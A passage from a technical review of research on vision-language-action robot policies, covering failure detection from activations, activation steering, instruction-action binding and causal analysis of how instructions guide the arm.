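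The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that varies over time. Gu and colleagues set this threshold by applying conformal prediction to the scores of successful episodes, so that a new successful episode stays below it throughout with a chosen probability. The guarantee assumes that new episodes resemble the earlier ones. On unseen tasks, false alarms were more frequent than the guarantee allowed in three of five settings.

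Because the sum can only grow, it partly tracks elapsed time, as the task-progress detector does, and failed LIBERO episodes last the longest. To remove this advantage, the researchers compared all LIBERO episodes of a task at the length of its shortest one. The table gives the AUROC of the version that uses the sum, alongside the best result from detectors that use only the policy's outputs, such as its token probabilities or the variation among repeated samples of its action.

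| Policy and setting | Tasks held out | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Outputs only, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 1 of 4 per robot | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 3 of 13 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

For π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO, detectors that used the model's outputs caught failures on unseen tasks at least as well as detectors that used its activations. The best of the output-based detectors needed ten sampled actions per step, which slows the robot down, so activations are mainly useful there because they are faster.

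Gu and colleagues also plotted π0-FAST's activations and found that failures from different LIBERO tasks fell into a common region, which they call the "failure zone". They interpret this as general knowledge about success and failure. However, they report that in most of these failures the arm moved erratically and ended up outside the camera's view. Images without an arm probably produce similar activations whatever the task. On the real robot, where failures were more varied, the plot showed no such region, and the AUROC on unseen tasks was only 0.64.

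For π0-FAST on LIBERO, the detector flagged 40% of failures after the first timestep, when it could respond only to the starting scene, the instruction and the first planned movement. It may have worked partly by recognising tasks that the policy often fails. Recognising such tasks would not have helped on the real robot, where the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for every task.

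### Locating the failure within an episode

In May 2026, Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, objected to labelling every step of a failed episode as a failure. If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, most of the episode was normal. Their detector also learns from outcomes alone, but its main training objective compares only the highest scores of a failed and a successful episode:

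$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big).$$

The loss is zero once the failed episode's peak is higher by the margin $m$. Another term finds the step where the score rises most sharply and requires the average score after it to exceed the average before it. A detector that only counted steps could satisfy both terms when failures last longer than successes, but its score would rise steadily. Park and colleagues report that the sharpest rise came close to the failure time marked by human annotators.

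*Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) measures how activations vary over a short window, regardless of what they represent. It estimates how varied the actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how well the observed change in the scene reveals the action. Actions become much less varied when the robot freezes and more varied when it moves erratically. The link between actions and scene weakens when the robot acts as though it were holding an object it never grasped.

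These measures have the same meaning in any policy, so a detector trained on one policy can be used on another without labelled failures from the new one. The measures can work even if the policy does not represent failure, since a frozen arm can also be recognised from its joint angles.

### Training only on what came before the failure

A failure detector can do well by recognising a mug already lying on the floor, when it is too late to prevent the accident. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (November 2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to mark on video when each mistake became apparent. They then trained a probe only on activations up to that moment.

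The probe averages the backbone's vectors for each camera and for the instruction, and an LSTM processes these averages over time. The backbone does not receive the movement that the action expert is generating, so the probe only has information from the camera images and the instruction. Because the other detectors in the study read the same averages or the policy's actions, the study does not show whether a robot policy's activations work better than those of an ordinary image model.

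The four studies tested their detectors in different ways:

| Detector | Policies | Held-out test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST | unseen tasks in LIBERO-10, SimplerEnv and on a real robot | AUROC of 0.64 to 0.85 |
| Park and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 | unseen tasks in LIBERO-10, VLABench and on a real robot | balanced accuracy up to 11.7% above the best earlier classifier |
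| Yang and colleagues | six models, including π0, π0.5 and ACT | a different policy, simulator or real robot, without labelled failures from it | 70% accuracy on real-world tasks |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | π0.5, GR00T N1.7 | unseen tasks, combinations and skills in simulation, and unseen real-robot tasks | early-detection score of 39 to 48 in simulation, 26 on the real robot |

These results cannot be ranked because the measures, tasks and failures all differ. The early-detection score is the share of failures flagged no later than the marked time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100, and one whose alarms are unrelated to the outcome scores about 20, so 26 on the real robot is a weak result.

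Podolinsky and colleagues also trained the same probe with other labels, which helps show what it reads. The first three columns of scores come from GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-X, a benchmark with harder variations of LIBERO. There the researchers held out individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or a whole skill, such as pushing a button.

| Steps of a failed episode labelled as failing | New tasks | New combinations | New skills | π0.5, LIBERO-10 |
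|---|---|---|---|---|
| every step up to the failure | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 47.9 |
| only the last 2.4 seconds before it | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 | 45.4 |
| every step of the episode | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 | 52.0 |
| the last 2.4 seconds and everything after | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 | 50.2 |

On new skills, the probes also trained on the aftermath of failures were no better than chance at warning in advance. They had probably learned what failed scenes look like, which does not improve the score on this measure. Factors other than the labels also affected the results. The LSTM version of the 2025 detector, which also learns from whole failed episodes but uses a threshold that varies over time, scored 30.1 on the same test. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, the choice of labels made no clear difference.

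The pre-failure probe may be recognising situations in which the policy usually fails, rather than signs of a coming mistake. Its labels mark every step of a failed episode from the first, when nothing has gone wrong. A probe trained with labels marking only the last 2.4 seconds should have picked up any distinct sign just before the mistake, but it scored only 25.5 on new skills. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because training on those labels discourages earlier alarms, while the score rewards them.

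Some failures probably have real warning signs. In 37% of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot acted on the wrong object, and an arm heading for the wrong object is visible before it gets there. One could test whether the probe uses such signs by comparing successes and failures that start from the same scene with the same instruction, so that the probe cannot predict the outcome from the difficulty of the situation.

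The probe also predicts which of ten failure modes is coming, including a missed grasp, a dropped object and no progress. The researchers merged the rare modes, which left seven classes on LIBERO-X. On the held-out LIBERO-X tests, the probe's balanced accuracy was 20% to 26%, against 14% for always predicting the same class. The correct class was among its top three predictions in 56% to 60% of cases. On unseen real-robot tasks, its top prediction was hardly better than chance.

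Podolinsky and colleagues tried to set alarm thresholds that guarantee both a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of early detections. When they required at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detections, their procedure found a threshold in 7 of 14 runs and returned none in the rest. In those seven runs, both guarantees held on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in five runs and the detection minimum in four. They also show examples of pausing the robot after an alarm and nudging it in the right direction, but they did not measure how often this works.

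### Correcting a missed grasp

*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, June 2026) combined failure detection with automatic correction for OpenVLA-OFT. Its probe is a four-layer neural network, so it can extract more than a linear probe. It reads the image tokens at layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT and outputs the coordinates of the objects involved in the task. It was trained on 50,000 activations paired with true object positions from the simulator.

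In 300 LIBERO-Plus episodes with rearranged objects, they compared the probe's error with the distance between the target and the place where the gripper first closed:

| Episodes | Probe's error | Gripper's distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |
| All | 6.9 cm | 23.6 cm |

The paper's text gives the probe's error in failed episodes as 12.4 centimetres, but the averages in the table fit 10.4 better. The gripper figures imply that about 58% of episodes failed. At that rate, the probe's overall error would be 7.5 centimetres using 10.4, or 8.6 using 12.4. Neither exactly matches the reported overall error of 6.9 centimetres.

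Zhang and colleagues conclude that the information needed for a correct grasp is still present and that the fault lies in converting it into movement. The gap of about 25 centimetres suggests that layer 8 contains better information about the target than the gripper's path reflects. But a hand that is 10 centimetres off will miss most household objects, and the probe's own error tripled in failed episodes, so the action stage may not be the only problem. The probe also doesn't indicate which object to pick up, so the policy could have located every object and reached for the wrong one.

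The reading is then used to check grasps. The system treats a grasp as failed if the gripper closes completely, or if the hand rises while the probe's position for the object stays the same. After one failure it moves the hand back and lets the policy try again. After another failure in the same area, it places an imaginary sphere of radius $r$ around the failed position $c$. For a hand at $x$, the function $h(x) = \lVert x-c\rVert^2 - r^2$ is positive outside the sphere, and a filter changes the policy's movement $u$ to

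$$u' = u + \max\left(0,\; \frac{-\gamma h(x) - \nabla h(x)^\top u}{\lVert \nabla h(x)\rVert^2}\right)\nabla h(x), \qquad \nabla h(x) = 2(x-c).$$

Suppose the hand is 10 centimetres from $c$, the radius is 8 centimetres and $\gamma$ is 1. Then $h$ is 36 and $\nabla h$ has length 20, so the filter shortens a 4-centimetre step towards $c$ to 1.8 centimetres. The filter keeps the hand away from where grasping failed, but its formula does not include the target's position, so the policy still has to find the object.

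With this system, the success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest improvement was for altered starting poses, from 31.9% to 40.3%. The researchers did not test a version without the probe, so it is unclear how much the probe contributed. A system could detect an empty grasp from a fully closed gripper without reading activations, and moving back gives the policy another attempt.

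### Steering that raises the success rate

Other researchers have tried to improve success by editing the activations themselves. Häon and colleagues had clamped neurons at one fixed value for a whole episode. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that strong fixed clamping could reduce OpenVLA's success on LIBERO from 71.37% to 1.8%. In June they proposed recalculating the value $\alpha_t$ at every step from the error $e_t$, the difference between the desired and actual height or speed:

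$$\alpha_t = k_1 e_t + k_2\,(e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_t) + k_3\,(e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

The constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ determine how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. The first term shrinks as the hand approaches the desired height, which kept success close to the unsteered rate. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, and rewarded for both steering and completing the task, raised success to 73.88% when steering height and 76.12% when steering speed. These gains are weak evidence that OpenVLA has hidden knowledge, because the controller itself learned from the outcomes of attempts.

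Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, argue that policies do have such knowledge and that the action expert fails to use it. For each task they ran 15 rollouts and recorded the activations at one layer of the expert. From the covariance matrix $R$ of these activations, they computed a conceptor, a matrix that preserves directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the others:

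$$C = R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

It multiplies a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha^{-2})$. With $\alpha = 1$, a variance of 9 gives a factor of 0.9, and a variance of 0.1 gives 0.09. They fitted one conceptor to successes, $C^+$, and one to failures, $C^-$, then combined them and applied the result to the activation $h$ with strength $\beta$:

$$C_{\text{steer}} = \big((C^+)^{-1} + (I-C^-)^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}, \qquad h' = \big[(1-\beta)I + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\big]\,h.$$

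A direction with a factor of 0.9 in successes and 0.5 in failures gets a factor of 0.47 in $C_{\text{steer}}$, while a direction with 0.9 in both gets only 0.10. The edit never amplifies a direction, and it has the least weakening effect on directions that vary in successes and hardly vary in failures.

In 30 new rollouts per task, the success rate of π0.5 rose from 43% to 76% on LIBERO-10 and from 40% to 55% on RoboCasa. GR00T N1.5 rose from 59% to 75% on RoboCasa. On MetaWorld, π0.5 gained 25 percentage points, but the figures are 57% to 82% in the text and 69% to 94% in the results table, which covers ten tasks. For LIBERO and MetaWorld, Miao and colleagues used policies from early in fine-tuning because fully trained ones rarely fail on those benchmarks. Further training would also have improved these early policies.

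RoboCasa provides better evidence of unused ability. Each episode has a new kitchen layout and new object positions, so an edit that pulled the arm towards one fixed place would not help. The policy must still have located the objects itself. The edit could still have improved something general, such as the steadiness of the arm's movement. π0.5 improved just as much with the success conceptor alone, so the contrast with failures was not essential on RoboCasa.

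The researchers also report that an edit fitted to one task often helped in another. This would again suggest that the edits have a general effect rather than recovering knowledge about a particular task. But some of these gains are impossible if measured against the main results, such as an increase of 67 percentage points for a task that already had a success rate of 80%.

In October, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, tested steering on a fully trained π0.5 in changed LIBERO scenes. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish activations in successful and failed rollouts, then used the classifier's weights $v$ as a steering direction for the activation $r$ of an action token:

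$$r' = r + s\,\alpha\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v, \qquad s \in \{-1,+1\}.$$

Average success on 15 tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. The same method raised the success rate of Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, from 35.4% to 55.4%.

Lei and colleagues chose the sign $s$ and strength $\alpha$ by trial for each task, whereas subtracting $v$ should always help if it simply pointed towards failure. They note that a direction that predicts failure need not cause it. They edited π0.5 only at the last of its ten denoising steps, when the action is nearly complete. The edit therefore changes the action by a tenth of the change it makes to the velocity, much like a small offset tuned to each task. Such an offset could correct a consistent miss even if it didn't improve the policy's estimate of where the object was.

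The researchers also chose tasks in which π0.5 already succeeded in roughly 10% to 85% of attempts, because they needed examples of both success and failure. Steering raised the success rate on these tasks, but this does not show that the policy has hidden knowledge of tasks it never completes.

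## Instructions as cues for trained movements, September to November 2026

When told to put a plate on the cabinet, a fine-tuned π0.5 may instead pick up the bowl and place it there neatly, as it did in training. Earlier studies attributed such errors to the scene triggering the task learned in it, or to movements tied to fixed coordinates. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, published in September 2026, proposes instruction-action binding instead, in which the instruction selects a familiar family of movements and vision then adjusts the movement to what the camera shows. Such a policy responds to both words and images but does not combine them to work out what the task requires.

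### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

The paper contrasts two idealised policies. A grounded policy works out what the instruction $\ell$ refers to, $r(\ell)$, finds it in the scene $s$, and acts on the result:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big).$$

A lookup policy compares the instruction with the training instructions $\ell_j$ and performs the movement that belongs to the nearest one:

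$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big), \qquad k(\ell) = \arg\min_j\, d\big(f(\ell), f(\ell_j)\big).$$

Here $f$ turns an instruction into a vector and $d$ measures the distance between two vectors. If the apple is on the left in every demonstration, both policies move left when told to pick it up. If someone then swaps the apple and the banana, the grounded policy moves right and the lookup policy still moves left.

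Imitation training may not distinguish between them. In flow matching, the action expert predicts the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from the noise to the action, given the mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$. Solving the mixture for $x_0$ gives

$$x_1 - x_0 = \frac{x_1 - x_t}{1-t},$$

so any information that determines the action $x_1$ is enough for a perfect prediction. If every "apple" demonstration moves sideways by −0.4, the instruction alone determines $x_1$, and both policies have zero error. Now suppose the apple is on the right in half the demonstrations, which then move by +0.4. At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, so the lookup policy can do no better than predict the average movement of 0, with a squared error of 0.16. The grounded policy still has no error. Adding more demonstrations with the apple on the left would never have revealed the difference.

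The lookup formula is too simple for a real policy because it omits the camera input. The behaviour described in the paper is closer to $\pi(a \mid s, k(\ell))$, where the instruction selects a movement and the scene still guides how the arm carries it out.

### What the policy does instead of the requested task

The researchers tested the official LIBERO version of π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, with 500 episodes for each suite and type of change. They first had to correct the benchmark, whose published code took the instruction from a file name. In the tests with altered instructions, the policy therefore received the original instruction while the simulator scored the new task. With the correction, the success rates in per cent were:

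| Suite | Unchanged | Instruction rephrased | Objects look different | Positions exchanged | Different task requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

The policy performs much better when a change leaves the trained movement valid than when it requires a different movement. GR00T N1.7 shows the same pattern, with at most 2.2% success in any suite when objects swap positions.

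To find out what the policy does when it fails, an annotator watched another 381 π0.5 rollouts and compared each with the original task, the requested task and the other trained tasks. The table leaves out two small groups, but the total includes them.

| Suite and change | Rollouts | Original behaviour | Another trained task, or a mixture | Correct or nearly correct | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
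| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Long: one new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long: new destination | 30 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial: location reworded | 60 | 1 | 7 | 47 | 5 |
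| Object: positions exchanged | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target moved 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Object: exchanged and moved | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 381 | 381 | 200 | 64 | 101 | 16 |

In total, 69% of rollouts followed a familiar behaviour, 27% were correct or nearly so, and 4% were incoherent. Excluding the reworded locations and the 10-centimetre shifts, where the familiar behaviour can still be right, raises the familiar share to 87%. A second annotator labelled 117 of the rollouts and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar.

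The 69% alone is weak evidence for binding, because a policy trained on a few dozen tasks will usually do something familiar when it fails, especially if nobody demonstrated the requested movement, as with some of the new verbs. The specific errors are more informative. When several parts of a Goal instruction changed, the policy switched to another trained task in 21 of 30 rollouts, which shows that the words affected what it did. The arm followed a target moved by 10 centimetres in 25 of 30 rollouts, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates. In the nine rollouts that combined both changes to the scene, another object stood near the target's usual place, and the arm followed that object every time.

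However, ten centimetres is a short distance. Li had found that π0 and three other policies never succeeded when the targets moved away from their two trained locations. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues report that π0 reached 42.5% of targets moved by less than 20 centimetres and none of those moved further. A policy that heads for the trained place and then grasps what it sees near its gripper would produce all these results. Zhang and colleagues also found that π0.5's action tokens attend more to the target when the gripper is close to it. The visual adjustment may therefore be a local correction that comes too late to change the arm's destination.

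Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching on steps from LIBERO-10 demonstrations to study the influence of language inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both models reacted little when a more general word replaced a specific one, or when the instruction named an object absent from the scene. They reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "right" for "left". The weak reaction to absent objects would fit a lookup policy, since an instruction with one strange noun is still closest to the original. But they compared every output with the original demonstration, so their measure shows that language affects the movement, but not whether the policy understood the instruction.

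### Reading and replacing the selected task

If the instruction selects a trained task, the selection should be visible in the activations that the action expert reads. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tests this on 45 Goal rollouts in which π0.5 performed a trained task other than the original. For each rollout, the researchers computed the backbone's keys and values for the starting image paired with the altered instruction, and for the same image paired with each of the ten trained instructions. They then ranked the trained instructions by the cosine distance between their last-layer keys and values and those of the altered instruction.

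Among ten candidates, the task that π0.5 actually performed ranked first in 34 of 45 cases and in the top three in 43. Guessing would put it first in 4 or 5, and a comparison based only on word overlap, with rarer words given more weight, put it first in 22. When the candidates came from different scenes, the performed task ranked first in only 7 cases, presumably because differences between the images outweighed the instruction.

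The image was the same for all ten candidates, so the ranking must reflect the instruction's effect on the activations. The ranking may still reflect language alone, because a language model without any image could detect that "stove" and "cooker" are related, which word overlap cannot. The test also covers only rollouts in which the policy switched tasks, so it does not show whether the same ranking would predict when the policy stays with the original task.

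The researchers then replaced these keys and values while the robot was moving. They used all 50 ordered pairs of Object tasks in which the second task's target was also in the first task's scene. At every call to the policy, they replaced the backbone's keys and values with those computed from the second task's starting image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer the second task's target than the original one in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of the 200 controls. With GR00T N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200. Neither policy completed the second task in any rollout, and success at the original task fell from 200 out of 200 to zero.

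This experiment shows that the replaced activations influence where the arm goes, but not that the instruction is responsible, because those activations also contain the other scene's image. That image is frozen at its first frame, so the policy gets no visual feedback on its progress, which may be why it never completed the task. π0.5 went to the new target in all four rollouts for 25 pairs and in none for 21. One possible reason is that LIBERO-Object targets occupy only two trained places. If both tasks in a pair used the same place, an arm guided by the frozen image could end up at the original object. The paper does not test this explanation.

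A smaller intervention avoids the problem by keeping the image fixed and changing only the instruction used to compute the last layer's keys and values. The resulting change in π0.5's next actions had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the demonstration for the inserted task and 0.18 with those for the other tasks. This is better evidence that the instruction selects a movement, although the test covers only one chunk of actions at a time.

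### Training on scenes that require different movements

The remedy implied by this diagnosis is to show the policy the same instruction in scenes that require different actions. The researchers call their version equivariant counterfactual training (ECT). For LIBERO, they mirrored or shifted the objects in a scene, transformed the recorded path of the hand to match, and replayed it in the simulator, keeping only the replays that completed the task.

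They also changed how training uses these examples. If $(s,\ell,a)$ is an original demonstration and $(s',\ell,a')$ its counterpart, the ECT loss puts both into the same update:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(s,\ell,a) + L(s',\ell,a')\big],$$

where $L$ is the ordinary imitation loss. The two halves share the same noise and flow time. The table gives π0.5's success rates with exchanged positions, averaged over three training runs with equal numbers of steps and examples per step.

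| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36 |
| With counterparts added | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56 |
| With counterparts and pairing | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 59 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new demonstrations. On requests for a different task, the average rose from 21% to 30% with the added data and was 28% with both the added data and pairing. Increasing the original demonstrations from 25% to 100% of the dataset hardly changed success with exchanged positions in three suites and lowered it in Object. For a policy trained only on the original demonstrations, further reinforcement learning on the familiar scenes and instructions changed results on exchanged positions and new tasks by at most 4 percentage points.

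They also trained π0.5 on a physical UR5e arm, using 400 demonstrations for each model. One model was trained on a single layout, with 100 demonstrations per object. The others were trained on four layouts, with 25 demonstrations per object in each layout. When the objects and the box were moved to new positions, the single-layout model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. The four-layout model trained without pairs succeeded in 30, and the one trained with pairs succeeded in 35. Each model had the same number of demonstrations, so the difference must come from their variety.

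These results support the claim that the original data were too uniform, but they do not isolate instruction-action binding as the problem, because a policy that had memorised coordinates would also benefit from seeing objects in more places. The Spatial suite, where every instruction names the same black bowl, provides more specific evidence. After ECT, when the instruction gave a new destination, the policy completed the original placement in 3 of 30 rollouts, down from 29 of 30. This fall shows that the policy usually stopped completing the old task, but not that it completed the new one. When the instruction named a new object, the policy still picked up the bowl. Across the four suites, the training data paired the same destination word with different places, but the Spatial data never required the policy to use the object's name.

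In an early version of the method, mirroring the Object scenes from front to back reduced success on the unchanged tasks from 94% to 24%, although the mirrored demonstrations were valid. Success was 93% with left-right mirroring and 97% with front-back mirroring combined with a shift. The researchers explain that front-back mirroring leaves the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image, so the policy cannot tell which movement the scene requires. But the named object is visible in both the original and mirrored scenes, and a policy that recognised it could have told them apart, so the failure suggests that the policy relied on the general layout.

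These early runs trained on one suite at a time. Success with exchanged positions never exceeded 12%, and it was 1% with left-right mirroring. The high rates in the table came from training on all four suites together. Pairing an instruction with two possible movements was evidently not enough to make the policy locate the named object.

Other groups reached similar diagnoses. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe "noun lock-in", where a policy that has only ever picked up the bowl may grasp it when told to push it. They argue that more demonstrations with the same pairing of noun and verb cannot teach the policy to separate the two. In the Goal suite, 27 of 33 new-verb rollouts kept the original behaviour, which fits this description. Liu and colleagues added distracting objects to the wrist camera's images, wrote more detailed instructions, and relabelled segments of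 random and failed movements with what the robot was actually doing. Success on 50 real-robot cases rose from 42% to 84%. Their separate failure tests covered distraction by nearby objects and lifting after an empty grasp, so the evidence on noun lock-in comes from an offline score. *CounterAlign* (2026) instead learns a reward for actions that match both the instruction and the scene.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

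Even if the training data allow a lookup policy, π0.5 may also have learned to locate objects. Zhang and colleagues examined this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, counting a "reach" if the gripper first closed on the requested object.

They first separated the effect of the scene from that of the instruction by requesting a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT and a smaller policy, TurboVLA, went to the original task's location in every episode, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene, in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 episodes respectively. Fine-tuned policies can therefore make similar errors when an object moves, whether they depend on the scene or on the instruction.

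π0.5 differed from the other two in its attention. When an object moved, the tokens of its name attended to its new location at 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0, they attended to it slightly less than average. This difference was already present before fine-tuning on LIBERO. Attention alone does not show that the policy uses the location, so Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the action:

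- **The grounding route:** image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to those image tokens.
- **The direct route:** action tokens attend to the instruction tokens themselves.

The researchers used attention knockout at every layer to cut off the image tokens, the action tokens or both from the instruction. They did this in 200 episodes in which the requested object had swapped places with another.

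| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reaches moved object | Closes at trained place | Completes task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of reaches excludes two tasks in which the object had moved to another task's trained location, which is why the policy could complete more tasks than it had reaches. Blocking the grounding route eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 uses the image to find the named object. Reaches more than doubled when the direct route was blocked, so that route normally pulls the arm towards the trained place. In the last row, where the policy received no information from the instruction, the arm still closed at the trained place in 86 episodes, so the scene must also contribute to the error.

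Zhang and colleagues also let the action tokens attend to another object's instruction while the image tokens attended to the correct one. When the target was the orange juice, this sent the arm to the other object's trained place in 16 of 50 episodes, compared with none otherwise. When the target was the alphabet soup, it had about the same effect as blocking the direct route. Hiding only the object's name from the action tokens made almost no difference, with 30 reaches instead of 29. The cue may be the whole sentence, or the other words may have picked up information about the name through attention.

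In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, because both routes direct the arm to the same place there. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) had found something similar on unchanged LIBERO tasks in *VLA-Trace*. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 succeeded in 96.5% to 99% of Goal, Spatial and Object episodes, but in only 39% of Long episodes. Only the instruction distinguishes the Goal tasks, so the Goal result shows that an instruction can select a trained task through the image tokens, without the direct route. Zhang and colleagues blocked routes only on Object tasks.

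When Shi and colleagues instead blocked all exchange between image and text in the backbone, success fell to 11.5% on Goal and to zero on Long. Blocking the direct route as well raised success on Long to 71.5%, so missing information alone does not explain the zero. Instruction tokens that had never attended to the image may have misled the action expert, which is a reason to interpret all of these blocking experiments cautiously.

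### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a correction that needs no training. At each denoising step, they compute the predicted velocity $v$ as usual, then once without each route. Their grounding cut here is narrower and only prevents the main camera's image tokens from attending to the names of objects. The differences estimate the effect of each route:

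$$v_g = v - v_{\text{no grounding}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{no direct}}, \qquad \tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d.$$

They set $a$ to 5 and $b$ to 1. Suppose the apple has moved to the right, but π0.5 predicts a sideways velocity of −0.6, towards its old place on the left. Without the grounding route the velocity is −0.8, and without the direct route it is −0.1. The grounding route's effect, $v_g$, is therefore +0.2, and the direct route's effect, $v_d$, is −0.5. The corrected velocity is −0.6 + 5(0.2) − 1(−0.5) = +0.9, towards the apple. Counterfactual Action Guidance, an earlier method that amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, could push the arm further left here, since the two effects add up to −0.3.

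The table shows the effect of each correction over the ten Object tasks with exchanged positions, with 20 episodes per task.

| Correction | Reaches out of 200 | Successes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42 | 33 |
| grounding effect removed | 23 | 22 |
| grounding effect amplified | 89 | 52 |
| direct effect removed | 75 | 58 |
| amplified grounding, no direct effect | 105 | 84 |

In the main test of 500 episodes, the combined method raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Amplifying the whole instruction barely changed success with exchanged positions, which was 16.4%. It also reduced reaches to the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place. The researchers had chosen $a$ and $b$ partly on episodes that were also in the main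 test, but the combined method also about doubled success on the remaining episodes, from 13.9% to 28.2%.

These gains are good evidence that π0.5 often has usable information about the moved object and fails to act on it, because the method supplies no object positions and only reweights the policy's own responses. But in four of the ten tasks, including those with ketchup and BBQ sauce, the arm still reached the moved object in at most 2% of episodes. The name "BBQ sauce" did not draw attention to the right object, so the method had no useful grounding effect to amplify. With the same method, π0 reached the moved object only 6 times in 500 episodes. RSS, a version of π0.5 with different fine-tuning, reached the moved BBQ sauce in 98% of episodes, so for that object the better response had to come from training.

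## Separating which object from where it is, October 2026

Blocking a route shows whether a policy depends on the information passing along it, but not what that information is. Suppose copying an activation from a "pick up the banana" run into another run turns the arm to the right. The activation could contain the request for a banana, the arrangement of the fruit on the table, or just a position on the right. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* describes an experiment that distinguishes these possibilities in π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot.

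The researchers describe the choice of a target with three variables. The visual variable $V$ is the layout, which assigns each object to a location. The semantic variable $S$ is the requested object. The geometric variable $G$ is the location of the requested object, and it follows from the other two:

$$G = V(S).$$

When the apple is on the left and the banana is on the right, $V(\text{apple})$ is left and $V(\text{banana})$ is right. If the apple is the requested object, $G$ is left, and the arm should go left. These variables describe only which of two locations the arm heads for. The grasp, speed and exact path would need their own variables.

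### Three comparisons

To find out which variable an activation carries, the researchers copy it from a donor run into an original run that uses the same noise. In the original run, the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right and the instruction asks for the apple. There are three kinds of donor run, A, B and C. The last three rows show which way the original run's arm should go if the copied activation carries the donor's value of one variable.

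| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's layout | banana left, apple right | apple left, banana right | banana left, apple right |
| Donor's instruction | banana | banana | apple |
| Donor's own movement | left | right | right |
| Original run with the donor's $V$ | right | left | right |
| Original run with the donor's $S$ | right | right | left |
| Original run with the donor's $G$ | left | right | right |

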